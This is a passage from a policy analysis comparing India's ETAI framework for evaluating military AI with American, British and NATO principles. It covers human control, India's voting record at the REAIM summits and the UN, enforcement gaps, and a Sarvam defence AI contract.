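An assessor applying the UK's principles would consider the effects on everyone involved, under the principle of human-centricity. That includes the civilian drivers and the operators, who might start ignoring alerts after so many false ones and miss a real threat. The assessor would also check that operators knew how often alerts were wrong, and that a named person had accepted responsibility for the system. Separate procedures would provide the details of the legal review.

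None of the four lists sets a minimum share of alerts that must be correct. The British text refers to "acceptable performance parameters" but gives no figures, since a suitable figure for a search tool would be far too low for a weapon. ETAI's criteria may contain thresholds for different uses, which would make ETAI more specific on this point than the other three lists.

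## What is distinctively Indian about ETAI and the policy around it?

ETAI stands out most clearly for its origin as a research laboratory's tool for evaluating systems, whereas the American, NATO and British principles are policy statements. India's diplomacy also differs, as it has stayed out of military AI agreements that the UK joined and that the US joined until 2026. India's stated position on human control is close to American and British policy. Whether India enforces its rules less strictly is unknown, because much of its internal procedure is not public.

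### A laboratory's tool and India's civilian principles

ETAI is an engineering document that DRDO considers suitable for other sectors too. The European Defence Agency's list of trustworthiness properties is similar, but India also uses ETAI as a statement of policy. In its 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, India offered the five principles as "a foundation for further discussions" on regulating military AI, though without the criteria, other governments have only five headings to discuss.

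Those headings resemble India's civilian AI principles. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published seven principles for responsible AI in February 2021. The electronics and IT ministry issued the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, which have their own seven principles.

| ETAI (2024) | Nearest NITI Aayog principle (2021) | Nearest principle in the AI Governance Guidelines (2025) |
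|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Safety and reliability | Safety, resilience and sustainability |
| Safety and security | Safety and reliability; privacy and security | Safety, resilience and sustainability |
| Transparency | Transparency | Understandable by design |
| Fairness | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and equity |
| Privacy | Privacy and security | None |
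| No heading | Accountability | Accountability |
| No heading | Positive human values | People first |
| No heading | None | Trust is the foundation; innovation over restraint |

All five ETAI headings have a counterpart in NITI Aayog's 2021 list. The two NITI Aayog principles missing from ETAI, accountability and human values, are the hardest to test in a laboratory. DRDO's drafters may have started from the 2021 list and kept what an evaluator can measure, but DRDO has not said so. The 2025 guidelines came out a year after ETAI, so they cannot be its source.

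ETAI's fairness and privacy headings may also have come from international standards. Gowri notes that India's national standards body takes part in the international subcommittee on AI standards, and that the defence ministry's standards directorate adopts Indian civilian standards so that products can serve both markets. An engineer familiar with those standards could have included both values without reading NITI Aayog's documents. Both are also common in other countries' civilian lists of AI principles. The source of the two headings is therefore unknown, although ETAI's institutional origin is distinctive among the four frameworks.

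### Human control outside ETAI

India has set out its position on human control in diplomatic papers and speeches. In the 2025 submission, India called human judgement and oversight "essential" for reducing risks and complying with international humanitarian law. It said that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to all weapons, including future ones, and endorsed the view that AI could help armies obey them. India did not specify how much judgement is enough or at what stage a person must exercise it, and American and British policy leaves both questions just as open.

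India also asked governments to regulate how armed forces use AI rather than the technology or its components. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by the defence ministry, illustrates this with lasers. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.) An international protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances. By the same reasoning, governments could forbid a particular use of an image classifier without restricting trade in the chips that run it. India added that governments should avoid stigmatising the technology, keep it available for development, and take account of "relevant national capacities". The last phrase could mean that a country with fewer test ranges and specialists should have lighter duties, though India did not say so.

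Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, a deputy chief of the army staff, went further in February 2026. He told a session at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that India must institutionalise human control "not as a slogan, but as law", according to PTI's *AI in Defence*. The law would sort military functions into those that AI may assist, those where it may recommend a decision, and those that must always remain with people. Neither the American directive nor the British policy sorts functions this way.

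Singhal also wanted the forces to test AI-enabled systems the way they test weapons. He said a model trained on clear satellite images would fail on a battlefield full of mud, smoke and deception.

Two days later he gave a keynote on the same themes, which Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) transcribed. He described a commander whose AI system recommended an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander paused and asked what information the system lacked. Civilians had begun to evacuate minutes earlier, and the system had mistaken them for enemy troops. Singhal did not say where or when this happened, so the story may be hypothetical.

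He then raised the harder problem of a commander who approves a strike that a system recommends with 90% accuracy. If the strike turns out to be wrong, the commander can use that number as a "moral buffer". Singhal answered that accountability cannot rest with a machine. He also wanted commanders to know what data a system uses and how its makers trained it, so that the "black box" becomes a "glass box". ETAI's transparency criteria are written for engineers and may not cover what commanders need to know.

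His speeches show what one senior officer wanted but create no legal duty. PTI reported no bill or draft rules. Indian defence writers also disagree about the limits of autonomy. Gowri describes stages in which people first take part in each decision, then supervise, and finally let the system run with minimal intervention once they have enough confidence in it. Singhal would keep some decisions with people permanently, however well the system performed.

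India's official position on nuclear weapons is firmer. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) reports that Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026 that humans would make any decision to use them. India had nevertheless abstained in December 2025 on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. Every other nuclear-armed state also abstained or voted against it, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

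Ballawar, a former associate of India's foreign ministry, presents ETAI as an attempt to put human control into practice, but the framework's published headings do not support that. India shares a broad commitment to human control with the US and the UK, but it is unknown whether the framework its engineers use reflects that commitment.

### Staying out of the summits, joining in at the UN

India has endorsed none of the three outcome documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Prasad reports in *AI in Warfare*, a paper for the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, that India did not endorse the 2023 and 2024 documents. India is also not among the 45 endorsers listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2026).

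The US and the UK both endorsed the first two. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia supported the 2023 call. In 2026 the UK endorsed again, but the US did not.

The US also led a Political Declaration in 2023, which contains voluntary commitments on testing, audits, senior approval of high-consequence systems and other matters. The U.S. State Department (2023) listed the UK, but not India, among the endorsers that November.

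| Text | India | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not on the November 2023 list | Led it | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | For, in committee | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |

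India's best-documented objections are to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to MP-IDSA, India argues that the technology is immature, that governments have not agreed what autonomy means, and that an early ban could hold back civilian uses. India also wants to keep its options open against China, which is building AI into its forces, and against a nuclear-armed Pakistan. It has long refused arms agreements that it sees as discriminatory, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars other members from acquiring them. It did join the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which apply the same ban to all members.

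These arguments explain why India might refuse a treaty, but they do not fully explain its absence from REAIM, whose documents are not binding. The content of those documents does not obviously explain it either. According to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), the 2024 text called for compliance with international law, human responsibility, reliable AI, appropriate human involvement and better explainability. Most of this matches what India told the UN a year later. Pakistan, India's rival, endorsed the 2026 document even though MP-IDSA counts it among the states that want a complete ban on autonomous weapons, so it evidently did not see endorsement as a concession.

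The forum may be part of the explanation. India wants governments to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group works by consensus, so India can block wording it dislikes. India chaired the group's proceedings in 2017–18. According to MP-IDSA, India would accept a voluntary declaration based on eleven principles that the group agreed in 2019, so its refusal to sign voluntary texts elsewhere seems to be an objection to who writes the rules.

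India has become more cooperative at the General Assembly. It voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but for a later one in committee in November 2025. India (2025) explained that vote by thanking the sponsors for trying to meet its concerns and repeating that the CCW was the right forum. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the final vote on 1 December as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

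That autumn India also backed a resolution on military AI more broadly, which set up informal exchanges among governments in Geneva. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and 5 against, including that of the US, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. IANS reported that Sehrawat told the disarmament committee India had co-sponsored the exchanges, which took place in June 2026.

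India objected to two paragraphs of the military AI resolution, saying that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that it does not accept obligations under human rights law there, including for AI (India, 2025). This blanket rejection clearly differs from NATO's principle of lawfulness, under which NATO governments can argue about whether human rights law applies in a particular case.

The objection may also help explain why UN resolutions suit India better than REAIM documents. At the UN, India can abstain on a paragraph, vote for the whole text and explain its vote on the record, whereas REAIM's published lists show only who endorsed the document. This is an inference, and Indian officials may have had other reasons.

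Prasad describes India's policy on REAIM as "wait and watch" and thinks it is a mistake, because countries that join early can write rules to suit their interests, while latecomers have to ask for changes, as India found with nuclear agreements. This is a strong reply to the worry about discriminatory bargains, since India's absence makes such a bargain more likely, but it is weaker if REAIM's influence is fading. RSIS notes that 85 states attended the 2026 summit but only 40 had endorsed its document by late February, compared with more than 60 in 2024. But RSIS rejects the idea that the UN process rivals REAIM, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

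India's refusal of all three REAIM texts sets it apart from the US and the UK, but its distrust of a binding treaty does not. MP-IDSA places the three countries in the same broad group, which would accept some regulation but not a complete ban, and finds that India and the US both lean towards treating existing law as sufficient.

### Enforcement and the Sarvam agreement

Gowri argues that, without explicit legal rules or penalties, organisations in India can ignore good practice when they build AI infrastructure. Gowri adds that money and skilled staff are scarce, and that defence and intelligence organisations develop their AI separately.

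By Gowri's standard, though, the American and British systems would also fall short, since both rely on internal rules rather than statutes. Gowri compares India mainly with civilian regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, and concedes that these laws are not directly about military AI. Comparing published duties is more useful. An outsider can find out which three American officials must approve an autonomous weapon and which British organisations must have a senior officer for responsible AI.

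Gowri names two Indian bodies, the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, which give strategic guidance and help the forces adopt AI. Gowri describes their work as coordination and planning, and mentions no power to approve or stop a weapon. Neither Gowri's survey nor ETAI's launch release sets out an approval process or names a responsible officer or a body that reviews individual systems. India may have all of these in classified orders or other published rules. Singhal's call to turn human control into law suggests that he also found the present arrangements insufficient, though he was not answering Gowri. Prasad had earlier proposed an institution to certify military AI tools, with its own testing centres.

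A recent contract gives India an opportunity to apply ETAI. On 27 October 2026 Sarvam, an Indian AI company, announced an agreement with the headquarters that coordinates the army, navy and air force. The agreement runs for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). Sarvam will design and deploy AI for operations, training and decision support, and all three services will have access to the same underlying models. A flaw in a shared model could affect every service at once, which makes evaluation more important.

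IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists target acquisition among the defence ministry's focus areas, as well as combining data across the "sensor-to-shooter loop", the chain from detecting a target to firing at it. The work is to proceed "with human oversight retained on operational decisions", but the report does not explain whether this means a person approving each strike or a commander approving a plan beforehand. It does not mention ETAI.

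The report places more emphasis on building the AI in India and running it on infrastructure the country controls. Singhal also paired trust with sovereignty, and Gowri warns that India still runs open-source language models on Western cloud systems. Indian ownership would reduce the risk that a foreign supplier withdraws its service, but it would not by itself make a model less likely to misidentify a truck. The agreement or later project contracts may require an ETAI assessment, but a news report based on the company's announcement is not enough to establish whether they do.
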